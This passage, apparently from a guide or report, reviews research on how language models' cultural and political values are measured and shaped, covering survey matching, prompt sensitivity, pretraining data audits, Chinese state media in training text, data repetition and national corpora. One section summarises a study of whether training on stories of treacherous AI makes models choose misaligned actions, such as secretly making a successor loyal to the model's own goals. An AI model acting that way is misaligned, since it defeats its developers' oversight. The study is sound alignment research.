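Telling GPT-5.4 that the user came from a particular country improved the match by only 0.007. Asking it to answer as a person from that country improved the match by 0.031, and asking it to predict such a person's answer improved it by 0.073. The three prompts ranked in the same order for Gemini and Qwen but made little difference for Claude. So at least some models can predict a population's opinions better than their own answers reflect them. A developer who asks a model for predictions will measure how well it can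 predict Czech opinions, rather than how well its answers to Czech users reflect them. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, while trust in institutions and views on democracy remained difficult to match.

Refusals complicate the scores because the distance covers only the questions a model answers. Gemini had the largest improvement, 0.075, but it answered 79 per cent of the questions in that condition, compared with 97 per cent for GPT-5.4.

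*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) replaces survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. One action is more secular or more "emancipative" (favouring autonomy, choice, equality and a say in decisions), and the other is more religious or more obedient. The twenty models tested chose the secular or emancipative action 80 per cent of the time when judging somebody else's behaviour, but 57 per cent when acting as a person's agent. Some models hardly changed between roles, while A-vibe, a Russian model, moved half the length of the religious–secular scale. The ranking of the models was more consistent than chance across roles, topics, languages and randomness settings.

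That makes GYROval useful for choosing between models, but it can't show how far any model is from a population's values, because no people have taken the test. The test also keeps its two options in a fixed order, and the secular or emancipative option came second in 91.5 per cent of the cases where the researchers could identify it. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look more liberal than it is.

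### Answers that depend on how the question is put

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. These changes often moved the average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. A developer who measured the baseline in one format and the follow-up in another could therefore report a cultural change larger than the typical difference between countries without having changed the model.

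Forcing a model to choose can also create an opinion. In earlier work, models had to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues added an option for indifference, the main findings of that work didn't hold.

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) acknowledges that question order and framing affect people's answers too, but argues that a model's answers should not change drastically when the meaning stays the same. Models also seem prone to agree with whatever they read. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. People who agreed with a statement tended to disagree with its opposite (correlations between −0.69 and −0.82), while models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too (0.61 to 0.81). If a model agrees that children owe their parents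 care, the developer should check that it doesn't also agree that children owe their parents nothing.

The language of the question also matters, though researchers disagree about how much. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 political topics in 16 languages. Each model wrote ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral ones on every topic in every language, about 74,000 passages in all. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell the passages in favour from those against, then used it to place the neutral ones on the scale between them. Language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did.

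Yet only 12 per cent of the variation was systematic. The other 88 per cent was among a model's responses to ten neutral requests on the same topic in the same language. Those requests differed in phrasing, genre and the aspect of the topic they covered. A single passage is therefore weak evidence of a model's position. All the models received the same translations, so an odd word in the Greek version would look like an effect of the language.

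Didenko and colleagues found smaller effects when they gave 11 models the same scenarios in English and Russian. Average scores moved by about 0.03 on each axis, and the models' ranking barely changed. Their test used only two languages and a forced choice, so it may have missed effects that appear when models write freely in 16 languages.

A developer can't assume that a model will take on Czech values when someone addresses it in Czech, because changing the language can shift a model's answers without moving them towards the views of the people who speak it. Durmus and colleagues found that questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model closer to people in the countries where those languages dominate. Three years later, Wedgwood and colleagues found that language alone changed the match by between −0.034 and +0.012.

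Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model writes at length. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five small open models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. They inferred each model's priorities from its short decisions, then asked it for 5, 10 or 20 arguments with the most important first. The two sets of priorities correlated only weakly, as did those from long answers of different lengths. Training the models as assistants helped a little. Small models may simply be bad at ranking arguments, which would exaggerate the mismatch. But few users ask an assistant to pick from four options, so a developer who tests only that format is testing behavior the public will rarely see.

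Errors in the survey data also affect the measured distance. A survey of 1,200 Czechs measures an evenly split opinion to within about 3 percentage points, assuming a simple random sample. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population would supply about 60 respondents, and the margin grows to roughly 13 points. Weighting usually widens it. Sampling error could therefore make a model that matches the group's true opinions look 10 points off, or hide a real 10-point gap. Comparing one half of the respondents with the other shows how large a distance chance alone produces, and a model can't be expected to do better than that.

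### Matching the answers but losing the connections between them

The distances so far treat each question separately, but people's opinions on different questions are correlated. Suppose half a population thinks that children must care for their parents, the other half thinks that the state should provide the care, and nobody holds both views. A model that simulates a thousand respondents could match the population's 50 per cent on each question by answering both at random. About 250 of its respondents would then hold both views and about 250 would hold neither, though nobody in the population belongs to either group.

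Williams and colleagues tested for this in January 2026, using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people from the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. They simulated answers with three versions of Phi-3 Mini, a small open model. The first had no information about any group. The second was instructed to answer as a member of the group. The third was OpinionGPT, an existing system fine-tuned separately for each group on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman and AskConservatives. They collected 500 answers to every question from each version.

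They first compared shares in the usual way. Fine-tuning brought the answers closer to the survey than the plain model's were for all ten groups, and the instruction did so for nine. Fine-tuning came closer than the instruction for eight of the ten. The instruction often collapsed a group's answers towards a single stereotype, while fine-tuning often produced more disagreement than the real group had.

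The researchers next compared how answers to different questions were connected in the simulation and in the survey. They calculated each group's average answer to each of the 175 questions with ordered answers, then measured how closely the averages for each of the 15,225 pairs of questions rose and fell together across the ten groups. If groups that valued religion more also respected authority more, for example, that pair would have a positive correlation. The researchers then scored how closely the whole pattern of correlations in the simulated answers matched the pattern in the survey, where 1 would mean an identical pattern and 0 no resemblance. They repeated the analysis after averaging the questions into 12 broad topics.

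| Source of the answers | Match between questions | Match between topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Model with an instruction | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Survey answers, shuffled | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods did barely better than shuffled answers on individual questions, and the fine-tuned model did no better on topics. Fine-tuning matched the shares more closely than the instruction did, but matched the pattern less closely. Its typical error on the size of the correlations between questions was slightly lower, at 0.638 against 0.679 for the instruction, but two halves of the real survey differed by only 0.006. Williams and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning separately for each group may let the versions diverge, whereas the instruction uses one model for all ten groups.

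The study is limited because it used one small model, only in English, and because Reddit's users are younger than the public. Each correlation also rests on ten averages from overlapping groups, so the results concern how groups differ and can't show which opinions the same person tends to hold together.

Libovický simulated individual respondents by putting 143 questions to four small models, running the whole questionnaire in one conversation and treating each conversation as one respondent. A Mistral model that reasoned before answering came closest to people's average answers. Its mean squared difference from Americans was 0.022, within the range of 0.009 to 0.024 that separates Western countries from one another. On the connections between answers, however, it was 1.62 away from Americans, while the human populations he compared were between 0.64 and 0.95 apart. The model's answers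 were more closely connected than people's, as they would be if every respondent held firmly to an ideology. A Llama model matched the averages less well (0.059) but the connections better (1.29). When Libovický took only the Mistral model's most likely output, its difference from Americans rose to 0.188, more than the difference between Americans and Iranians.

The lost connections between a person's answers matter most for a survey simulator, or for an assistant asked to speak as a devout Catholic from a village, because a believable person needs opinions that fit together. A table of percentages for each question does not preserve these connections, so the developer should store each respondent's answers together, with suitable protection for privacy.

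### A test to run before and after

A developer can guard against most of these problems with a fixed procedure.

1. Write the test down before changing any data. The record should name the population, the survey's date and sampling method, the exact questions, the model's version and settings, the number of answers per question and the distance formula. Libovický recommends dozens of answers for each question.

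2. Hold some questions back. They must stay out of the training data, along with close paraphrases, and some should cover topics that the training data doesn't touch at all. Khan and colleagues found that agreement with a culture on a few issues was a poor predictor of agreement on others. Because survey questions are public and models may have met them in pretraining, at least some of the held-back questions should be new, with fresh answers from the population.

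3. Put every question in several ways. That means both orders of the options, a reversed version of the statement, several wordings and every language that users will speak. The average is the score, and the spread shows how much of any improvement could be noise. Didenko and colleagues cite evidence that, for the same money, swapping the order of the options gives more reliable results than repeating one order.

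4. Include requests that real users might write. A daughter's message about her mother will reveal more than "agree or disagree?", especially if the test puts the model in the role it will have in use. Another model can label the stances in the replies, but people from the target population should check a sample of the labels. The classifier that Amayuelas and colleagues used had a correlation of only 0.31 to 0.37 with individual human raters, while two people rating the same passages reached 0.64. It did considerably better on averages for whole topics.

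5. Give results for each group chosen in advance, with the number of respondents and the margin of error. A national average can hide a model that has two groups the wrong way round. If the developer claims that the model works for combinations such as older rural women, the test needs enough older rural women to support the claim.

6. Report what the distances leave out, including refusals, answers that people give and the model never does, and, where the model simulates respondents, the correlations between questions.

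7. Set dates for repeating both halves of the test. The model needs a new test after every change to its data or version. The population needs one as opinion moves, and the World Values Survey's waves, which come five to ten years apart, may be too slow for subjects such as migration. A short yearly poll on the most changeable questions would fill the gap. When new survey results arrive, the developer should score the existing model against them before retraining it. If the model and the test are unchanged and the gap has grown by more than the margin of error, public opinion has probably moved.

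## Auditing and selecting pretraining text

After recording a baseline, the developer can turn to the data, starting with the pretraining text. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 17,000 years to get through a trillion tokens, so an auditor has to estimate what the collection contains from a small part of it.

### Counting opinions in a sample

An audit usually starts with a random sample of documents. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, labels each one, and people label some of the same documents to check how often the classifier is right. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the training data of three families of open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which were chosen because their training collections do not overlap.

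They drew their samples using reservoir sampling. The program keeps the first 200,000 documents it reads. After that, it adds the nth document with a probability of 200,000 ÷ n, replacing a randomly chosen document in the sample. Every document has the same chance of ending up in the final sample, and nobody has to count the collection first.

Ceron and colleagues sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3, Olmo 3's main pretraining collection, and 200,000 from most of the others. They excluded code and mathematics, then removed documents that weren't in English. With samples this large, the sampling error on a share of 4 per cent is less than 0.1 percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

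Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, together labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, where "neutral" includes text with no political content.

| Collection | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 late pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
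| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Olmo 3 fine-tuning | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO mix | Olmo 3 preference data | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

The accuracy of these counts depends on the classifier. On 2,923 news articles with human labels, it correctly identified 59 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 75 per cent of the right-leaning ones. On 145 documents from Olmo's own training data, it identified 81 per cent of the left-leaning documents and 89 per cent of the right-leaning ones. It missed a larger share of the left-leaning documents in both tests, so the true imbalance may be larger than the table shows.

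False alarms are harder to judge. In the news test, the classifier gave a political leaning to 14 per cent of the neutral articles. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary web pages must be much lower, because it gave a leaning to only 6 per cent of all the documents in Dolma 3. But when about 94 documents in 100 are neutral, even a 2 per cent rate would account for nearly a third of the documents given a leaning. The 145 documents included no neutral ones, so they can't be used to measure the false-alarm rate. An auditor should have people read a few hundred documents from the real collection that the classifier marked as having a leaning.

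Ceron and colleagues also counted pages from well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09 per cent of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20 per cent. This agrees with the classifier's results, but the count covered only pages that the classifier had already labelled left or right. The list of outlets was also uneven, with 74 of the 94 classed as left-leaning.

A left–right total is a crude summary. The classifier's instructions defined the two sides in American terms, which would fit Czech politics poorly. The two sides also covered partly different topics, with left-leaning documents often dealing with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A developer who wants to know which views on welfare the text contains has to count stances on welfare specifically.

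For this, Ceron and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, record whether each document supported or opposed eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration. The score for a policy is

(documents in support − documents opposed) ÷ (documents in support + documents opposed)

so 300 documents in support and 100 opposed would give 0.5. Two people labelled 200 documents to provide a check. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Where people disagree that much about what a document supports, a classifier's score means less.

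Random samples contain too few pages on narrow topics. If one page in 100,000 discusses whether children should look after their parents, a sample of 500,000 will contain about five such pages. The alternative is to search the whole collection for keywords. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, did this for 32 cases before the United States Supreme Court. For a case about executions, they searched for phrases such as "lethal injection" and found 206 documents in Dolma. A model then rated each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.68 with human ratings of 80 documents. The results hardly changed when the researchers left out a random fifth of the documents. That doesn't test the choice of keywords, which could miss documents by people who oppose a practice, because they often have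 their own name for it.

### Why a strong correlation is not enough

Ceron and colleagues next compared the text with the models. They took 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week, and collected 2,160 answers per statement from each model. They used these answers to calculate each model's stance on the same eight policies. Across seven pairings of a model with its training data, the correlation between the two sets of stances averaged 0.88, ranging from 0.66 for Pythia to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after fine-tuning. Pythia gave many invalid answers, and its correlation could be due to chance.

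So the policies that the text favours most are generally the ones that the models favour most. As Ceron and colleagues acknowledge, this correlation doesn't show that a developer could change a model's stance by changing the text. Each figure is calculated from only eight points, and for Falcon 2 the plausible range runs from 0.46 to 0.98. More importantly, the four pretraining collections have almost the same pattern of stances, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so Falcon 2 would probably match Pythia's text about as well as its own. The comparison includes no collection with the opposite leaning, so it doesn't test whether a model trained on one would lean that way too.

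A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If a model's stances were all twice as strong as those in its text, the correlation would be 1. A developer who shifted the text by ten points would not know whether to expect the model to shift by two points or thirty. To find out, someone has to change the text and keep everything else the same.

### Experiments that change the text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six linked studies. The researchers began by searching for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open multilingual collection of text from web crawls. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had either scripted for newspapers or circulated through an app for studying approved ideas. They counted a match when two documents shared many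 five-word sequences.

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who blocked official sites would therefore keep most of the state's wording, because other people had copied it. Removing duplicates would not solve the problem either, since CulturaX had already been deduplicated.

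The second study tested whether commercial models had been trained on such text. The researchers gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases that were typical of state media, and the models completed between 3 and 10 per cent of the phrases almost word for word. The phrases were therefore probably in the training data, but this doesn't show that they changed any model's answers.

The causal evidence comes from the training experiment, in which Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13b, a model trained on very little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or general web text with no state-media matches. They then gave every version the same fine-tuning in English and asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's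 was more favourable to the government. The version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer nearly 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no change. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

When the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web documents both answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country.

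Because the researchers changed only the text, the text must have caused the difference. The size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial model, because these articles came at the end of pretraining, and models retain recent training best. There was also little other Chinese text to offset them. The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much.

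The next two studies audited commercial models by changing the language of the question. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to Chinese and English versions of the same questions, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.8 per cent for questions about other subjects. GPT-4o and two Claude models showed the same tendency when another model judged their answers, and it also appeared with real users' questions. Because these experiments varied the language of the question rather than the training data, they show that asking in Chinese changes the answer, but not how much of the change comes from state media and how much from ordinary Chinese writing being kinder to China. Outsiders can rarely separate such causes. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*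 points out that a model's home region affects its training data, languages and moderation rules at once.

The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their language. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the national language were more favourable to the government, relative to their answers in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from the rest in many other ways. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memory test, the language comparison and the 37-country study with newer models, and the main patterns held. Together, the studies make a good case that state media already affects commercial models, but only the Llama experiment manipulated the training text.

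That experiment added documents to a finished model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from the start, on about 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. They wanted to test whether a model that reads many stories about treacherous AI becomes more likely to act treacherously. Each of their 4,174 test questions described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, the model must decide whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The misalignment score is the share of questions on which the model picked the bad action.

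For each of about two-thirds of the questions, the researchers also generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI system faced a similar situation. They generated none for the remaining questions, to see whether any effect would spread to them.

| Training text | Score on questions with matching documents | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
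| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added documents of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added documents of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, even though the filter flagged 9 per cent of the pretraining text and the additions made up only 1 per cent. The effect weakened with later training but did not disappear. Developers may not need to retrain from scratch to use the method, because adding the documents only in the last tenth of training achieved most of the benefit.

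These results concern how an AI system should behave, not a population's values. Tice and colleagues wanted the model to choose a particular action as close to 100 per cent of the time as possible. A developer who wants a model to reflect Czech opinion on the duty to care for parents has to match a proportion, because a little over half the population supports that duty. Nobody has shown that adding a certain share of documents for and against the duty would produce that proportion. It still holds that a small amount of deliberately chosen text can have a large effect, and that a developer should try adding text before relying on removal.

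### Choosing sources and filtering them

Developers can change an existing collection in three main ways. They can take more from some sources and less from others, filter out some documents, or repeat some documents.

Changing the sources helps only if the new ones contain different views. Ceron and colleagues found that collections built by different makers with different selection rules leaned the same way on every policy, though the strength of the lean varied on foreign and economic policy. Replacing one general web crawl with another will therefore probably do little. Local newspapers, parliamentary debates or forums for carers would bring in different writers, but each would over-represent its own kind of contributor.

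Filters can remove people's writing without anyone intending it. To build a typical quality filter, developers choose texts they consider good, often Wikipedia, books and news, and train a small classifier to tell these from ordinary web pages. They then score every page by its resemblance to the good texts and discard the pages with low scores. *Data Caricatures* (2025), a study of African American Language in pretraining collections, lists 16 filters in use, including newer ones that use a language model to rate each page.

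*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) tested a quality filter like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3 on articles from American high school newspapers, and matched the schools with census data. The filter gave higher scores to writing from larger schools, from cities, and from places with better-educated residents and more expensive homes. *Language Models* (2023) notes that these scores did not match other signs of quality, such as factual accuracy or winning a Pulitzer prize.

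Other kinds of filter have similar problems. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reviews research on C4, a widely used web collection whose blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned marginalised groups. *AboutMe* (2024) applied ten quality or English-language filters to pages on which website owners describe themselves. The share of pages each filter removed varied with the owner's subject and region.

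A modest difference in removal rates can halve a group's presence. Suppose people in a rural region write 4 per cent of a country's pages. If a filter keeps one in ten of their pages and one in five of everyone else's, their share of what remains is

(0.04 × 0.1) ÷ (0.04 × 0.1 + 0.96 × 0.2) = 0.02

or 2 per cent. A left–right audit might not notice, because the filter could remove rural people of every political persuasion.

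A developer can check a quality filter by running it on pages whose authors' backgrounds are known and comparing the share of each group's pages that pass. If the gap is large, the developer can lower the passing score for the group with the lower pass rate, retrain the filter on good writing from the target population, or stop using the filter. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) treats the benefit of quality filters as an open question, and cites RefinedWeb as a collection whose makers focused on removing duplicates instead.

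### How much text it takes to change a share

Suppose a collection of 1,000 billion tokens contains 20 billion from the target country, or 2 per cent, and the developer wants 10 per cent. If k is the number of passes over the country's text and everything else stays,

20k ÷ (980 + 20k) = 0.1

which gives k = 98 ÷ 18, or about 5.4 passes. If the developer doesn't want to repeat anything, the country's 20 billion tokens must be a tenth of the total, so the total has to shrink to 200 billion. That means discarding 800 billion of the other 980 billion tokens. There are also routes in between.

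| Approach (billions of tokens) | Country's text | Other text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| Repeat 5.4 times | 109 | 980 | 1,089 |
| Repeat 5 times, same total as before | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Repeat twice and discard 620 | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Discard 800 | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Add 89 of new text | 109 | 980 | 1,089 |

Discarding most of the collection would deprive the model of much of its general knowledge. New text is the best option where a country can find it, which is one reason to build national collections. Most developers will repeat the text they have, so they need to know how many passes they can make before repetition stops helping.

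Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this by asking how much fresh text would have done the same job. If two passes over 10 billion tokens leave a model as good at predicting unseen text as a single pass over 19 billion, the 10 billion repeated tokens were worth 9 billion fresh ones, or 0.9 each. In their experiments, tokens in a second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token. With more passes, the average value of a repeated token fell, and it reached one half after roughly

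2.7 × (training tokens ÷ model parameters)^0.24

passes. That is four or five passes for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for one trained on 300. Earlier work had found that up to about four passes were nearly as good as fresh text.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and the 1,089 billion tokens in the example, the formula gives about nine passes, so 5.4 looks acceptable. The formula assumes that the developer repeats the whole collection, and Chai and Xiong found that repeating only part of it does less damage. But they derived the formula from models with at most 361 million parameters, so nine is a guess, and they measured how well models predict text, not which opinions the models express.

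Too much repetition harms a model, which older formulas didn't allow for. In those formulas, each pass was worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so extra passes would become useless but never harmful. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that a model's predictions began to get worse when the researchers repeated a target set too many times. The order of repetition matters too. Chai and Xiong got much worse results when they repeated each portion of the text many times in a row than when they went through all of it before starting again.

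Repetition stops helping sooner when a dataset is small. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) describes models trained for 100 passes on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, in which the larger datasets held up better under repetition. This is a problem for small language communities, whose text must be repeated the most to reach a given share of the training data.

Trial runs can mislead developers about the best mixture. To save money, developers usually test different mixtures on a fraction of the full budget. With a sixteenth of the budget, a 10 per cent share in the example would be 6.8 billion tokens. The trial could take these from the country's 20 billion without repeating anything, so it would miss the harm from repetition. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with web text. For their largest model, a trial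 of this kind missed the best web share by 85 percentage points. They reduced the error to 10 points by shrinking every source by the same factor as the budget. In the example, the trial would then get only 1.25 billion tokens of the country's text and go through them 5.4 times, the same number of passes as in the full run.

Repeating text adds no new writers, even when it improves the model. If one newspaper wrote a third of the country's text, it still accounts for a third after five passes. Models are also more likely to memorise repeated phrases, so training on a person's blog five times increases the risk that a model will reproduce it.

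### Why text is not a sample of opinion

A developer could do all of this well and still end up with the wrong values, because a country can be well represented in the text even when its people's opinions are not. For example, neither text in Czech nor text about Czechia is a record of what Czech adults think about looking after their parents. Text in Czech includes translated manuals, company websites and copied press releases, and text about Czechia includes a great deal by foreign journalists and tourists.

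Unlike a survey, which counts each person once, a text corpus gives more weight to people who write more or whose writing is copied more often. CulturaX is an extreme case, because its scripted articles repeating one institution's wording outnumber its pages from Wikipedia. States can also remove opinions from the text. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* observes that decades of digital censorship have altered the text available for training, so a developer who collected every Chinese page still online would still miss what people could not publish.

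Ordinary writing habits also distort the record, because people seldom argue for something that nearly everyone around them accepts. Nearly all the Chinese survey respondents accepted the duty to care for an ill parent, but few would have had any reason to write an essay about it. Someone who resents the duty has more reason to write one. Counting essays could therefore suggest that the duty is controversial, even though the survey found that nearly everyone accepts it.

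Xu and colleagues' work on Supreme Court cases gives some idea of how far training text and public opinion can diverge. For each of 32 cases, they compared models' stances with survey answers from at least 1,500 Americans and with the stances of documents in the training data. The stances of two Olmo models correlated with those in Dolma, their training collection, at 0.57 and 0.63, but did not correlate significantly with the views of the public, Democrats or Republicans. If the text had been a good sample of public opinion, models that followed the text would have followed the public too. Not every model showed this pattern. Llama 3 70B matched Democrats about as well as it matched a collection similar to its training data, and the multilingual model BLOOMZ matched none of the collections tested.

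The same comparison is useful before training. A Czech developer can search the collection for pages about whether people have a duty to care for their parents, count how many support and oppose it, and compare the result with the survey. Among Czechs who took a side, about 79 per cent supported the duty (56 in favour and 15 against). If the pages were evenly divided, the text would understate support.

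Correcting the imbalance is harder than finding it. To turn an even split into 79 per cent, the developer would have to count each supporting page nearly four times. If many of those pages came from religious websites, the model would also train on nearly four times as much of their text about marriage, abortion and schools. Fixing those topics would disturb others, and a country has thousands of contested questions. It makes more sense to select pretraining text so that every group's arguments appear in the group's own words, with enough examples for the model to learn them. The proportions can be left to later stages, where the developer can ask people directly.

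## Building national and community text collections

If existing collections hold too few of a population's arguments, the developer has to add new text. Suppose a small country wants a model to learn from its regional newspapers, parliamentary debates and recorded interviews with older people. Someone has to find these sources, ask the rights holders for permission, scan the paper, transcribe the tapes and decide who may use the result. The country can then train a model from scratch. It can save most of the cost by continuing to train an existing model instead, but that model will keep much of what it learned from its original text.

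People often call a model trained on a national text collection "sovereign." The term suggests that a model built in a country will reflect that country's values, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Finding the text

BigScience, the volunteer workshop behind the governance plan of Jernite and colleagues, built one of the largest such collections. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. The workshop used it to train BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. The choice of languages depended mainly on which communities took part. At events run with groups such as Masakhane, a network of African researchers, and LatinX in AI, participants listed 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. They also proposed 456 websites to widen the geographical range. Sources that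 people picked made up 62 per cent of the finished collection.

The other 38 per cent came from OSCAR, a ready-made web crawl. The organisers used it because they were short of about a third of the text that their computing budget called for, and because they wanted BLOOM to be comparable with earlier models, which had relied on crawled text. Native speakers of 13 languages set the thresholds for filtering the crawl. They also wrote the lists of flagged words, targeting pornographic spam rather than any mention of sex, which should avoid some of the damage that crude blocklists do. The filters removed 5 per cent of the Basque documents and 49 per cent of the Bengali ones.

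ROOTS was unbalanced despite wide participation in building it. English makes up 30 per cent of the collection and simplified Chinese 16 per cent. The languages grouped under Africa, which exclude Arabic, total 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 1,322 for those of Eurasia. African researchers could choose only from text that had already been digitised. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on medium and large digital sources still over-represents privileged voices. They document the text but do not test BLOOM's values.

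Switzerland started from a general web collection instead. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built mainly by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre. The team trained the models on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 60 per cent of it in English. It also gathered about 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss text from the only four sources that met its standards for availability and licensing. About two-thirds was court decisions, and the rest was parliamentary business, pages from Swiss web addresses and writing in Romansh, the smallest national language.

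The team then left all of it out of pretraining, to keep the process "as neutral as possible". Many of the Swiss web pages probably got in anyway, because they came from a general collection that the team did use. Leaving out local text doesn't make the training data neutral, since general web collections have biases of their own. Including the Swiss text might have changed little, as its 6.8 billion tokens are less than 0.05 per cent of the total.

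The text for Romansh, a small language, comes to a little over 200 million tokens in six written forms, taken from municipal and cantonal law, dictionaries, Wikipedia and an existing bilingual collection. A model could learn vocabulary and grammar from these sources, but it would learn little about what Romansh speakers think of caring for their parents.

Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) coordinates Latam-GPT, a regional project to which institutions across Latin America contribute text. In 2025 CENIA put the collection at more than eight terabytes, about five times the size of ROOTS. CENIA's main argument for the project concerns knowledge: foreign models cover too little of the region's history, culture and ways of speaking. A claim that the model reflects the region's values would run into the same difficulty as a model for "Europeans", and the developer would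 have to compare the model with survey answers country by country. Relying on institutions for text also skews the collection towards formal writing, which is mostly what universities and public bodies preserve.

### Permission and control

Nobody asked most of the people whose writing is in ROOTS for their consent. Laurençon and colleagues say that identifying and asking the individual writers in a web crawl is almost impossible, and they admit that this is hard to reconcile with the project's own principles.

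Apertus relies on website owners to opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the crawlers a site wants to block and the pages they should not collect. In January 2025 the Apertus team fetched these files for up to two million of the largest web domains, then removed the blocked pages from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. Website owners have more control when a refusal also covers text collected years earlier. Still, the team treated the lack of a refusal as permission, and the decision to refuse belongs to whoever runs the site, who may not be the person who wrote the post. If newspapers block AI crawlers more often than shops do, opting out will also change the mix of writing that remains.

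Jernite and colleagues planned a stricter system for BigScience, with a chain of agreements that would apply to the text wherever it went. A rights-holder, such as a writer or a radio station, decides whether to share. A provider, such as an archive, brings the text in, and a host stores it, preferably close enough to the provider that both work under similar laws and understand complaints in the same way. Model developers apply to the host for access. Everyone in the chain must pass on the conditions they received and may add more. A stewardship organisation, similar in some ways to a data trust, offers standard licences to those who cannot afford to write their own and gives the parties a place to negotiate.

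The plan only works if people can't copy the text freely. If someone finds their private messages in the collection, the host must delete them, but that achieves little if fifty developers have their own copies. Developers would have to promise not to pass the text on, and might have to fetch a fresh version after a fixed time. These updates make experiments harder to repeat, and they don't remove anything from a model that has already trained on the messages. BigScience followed part of the plan when it first released ROOTS. It gave people who accepted its ethical charter access to a large subset, and kept back the rest while it worked out terms for each source.

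Indigenous data governance goes further, because it treats a people as having collective rights over data about its members, language, land and knowledge. Copyright and privacy law mostly protect individuals and companies, so a use can be legal, and every individual can have consented to it, while the people as a whole loses control of something it values. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out what collective control requires:

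- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
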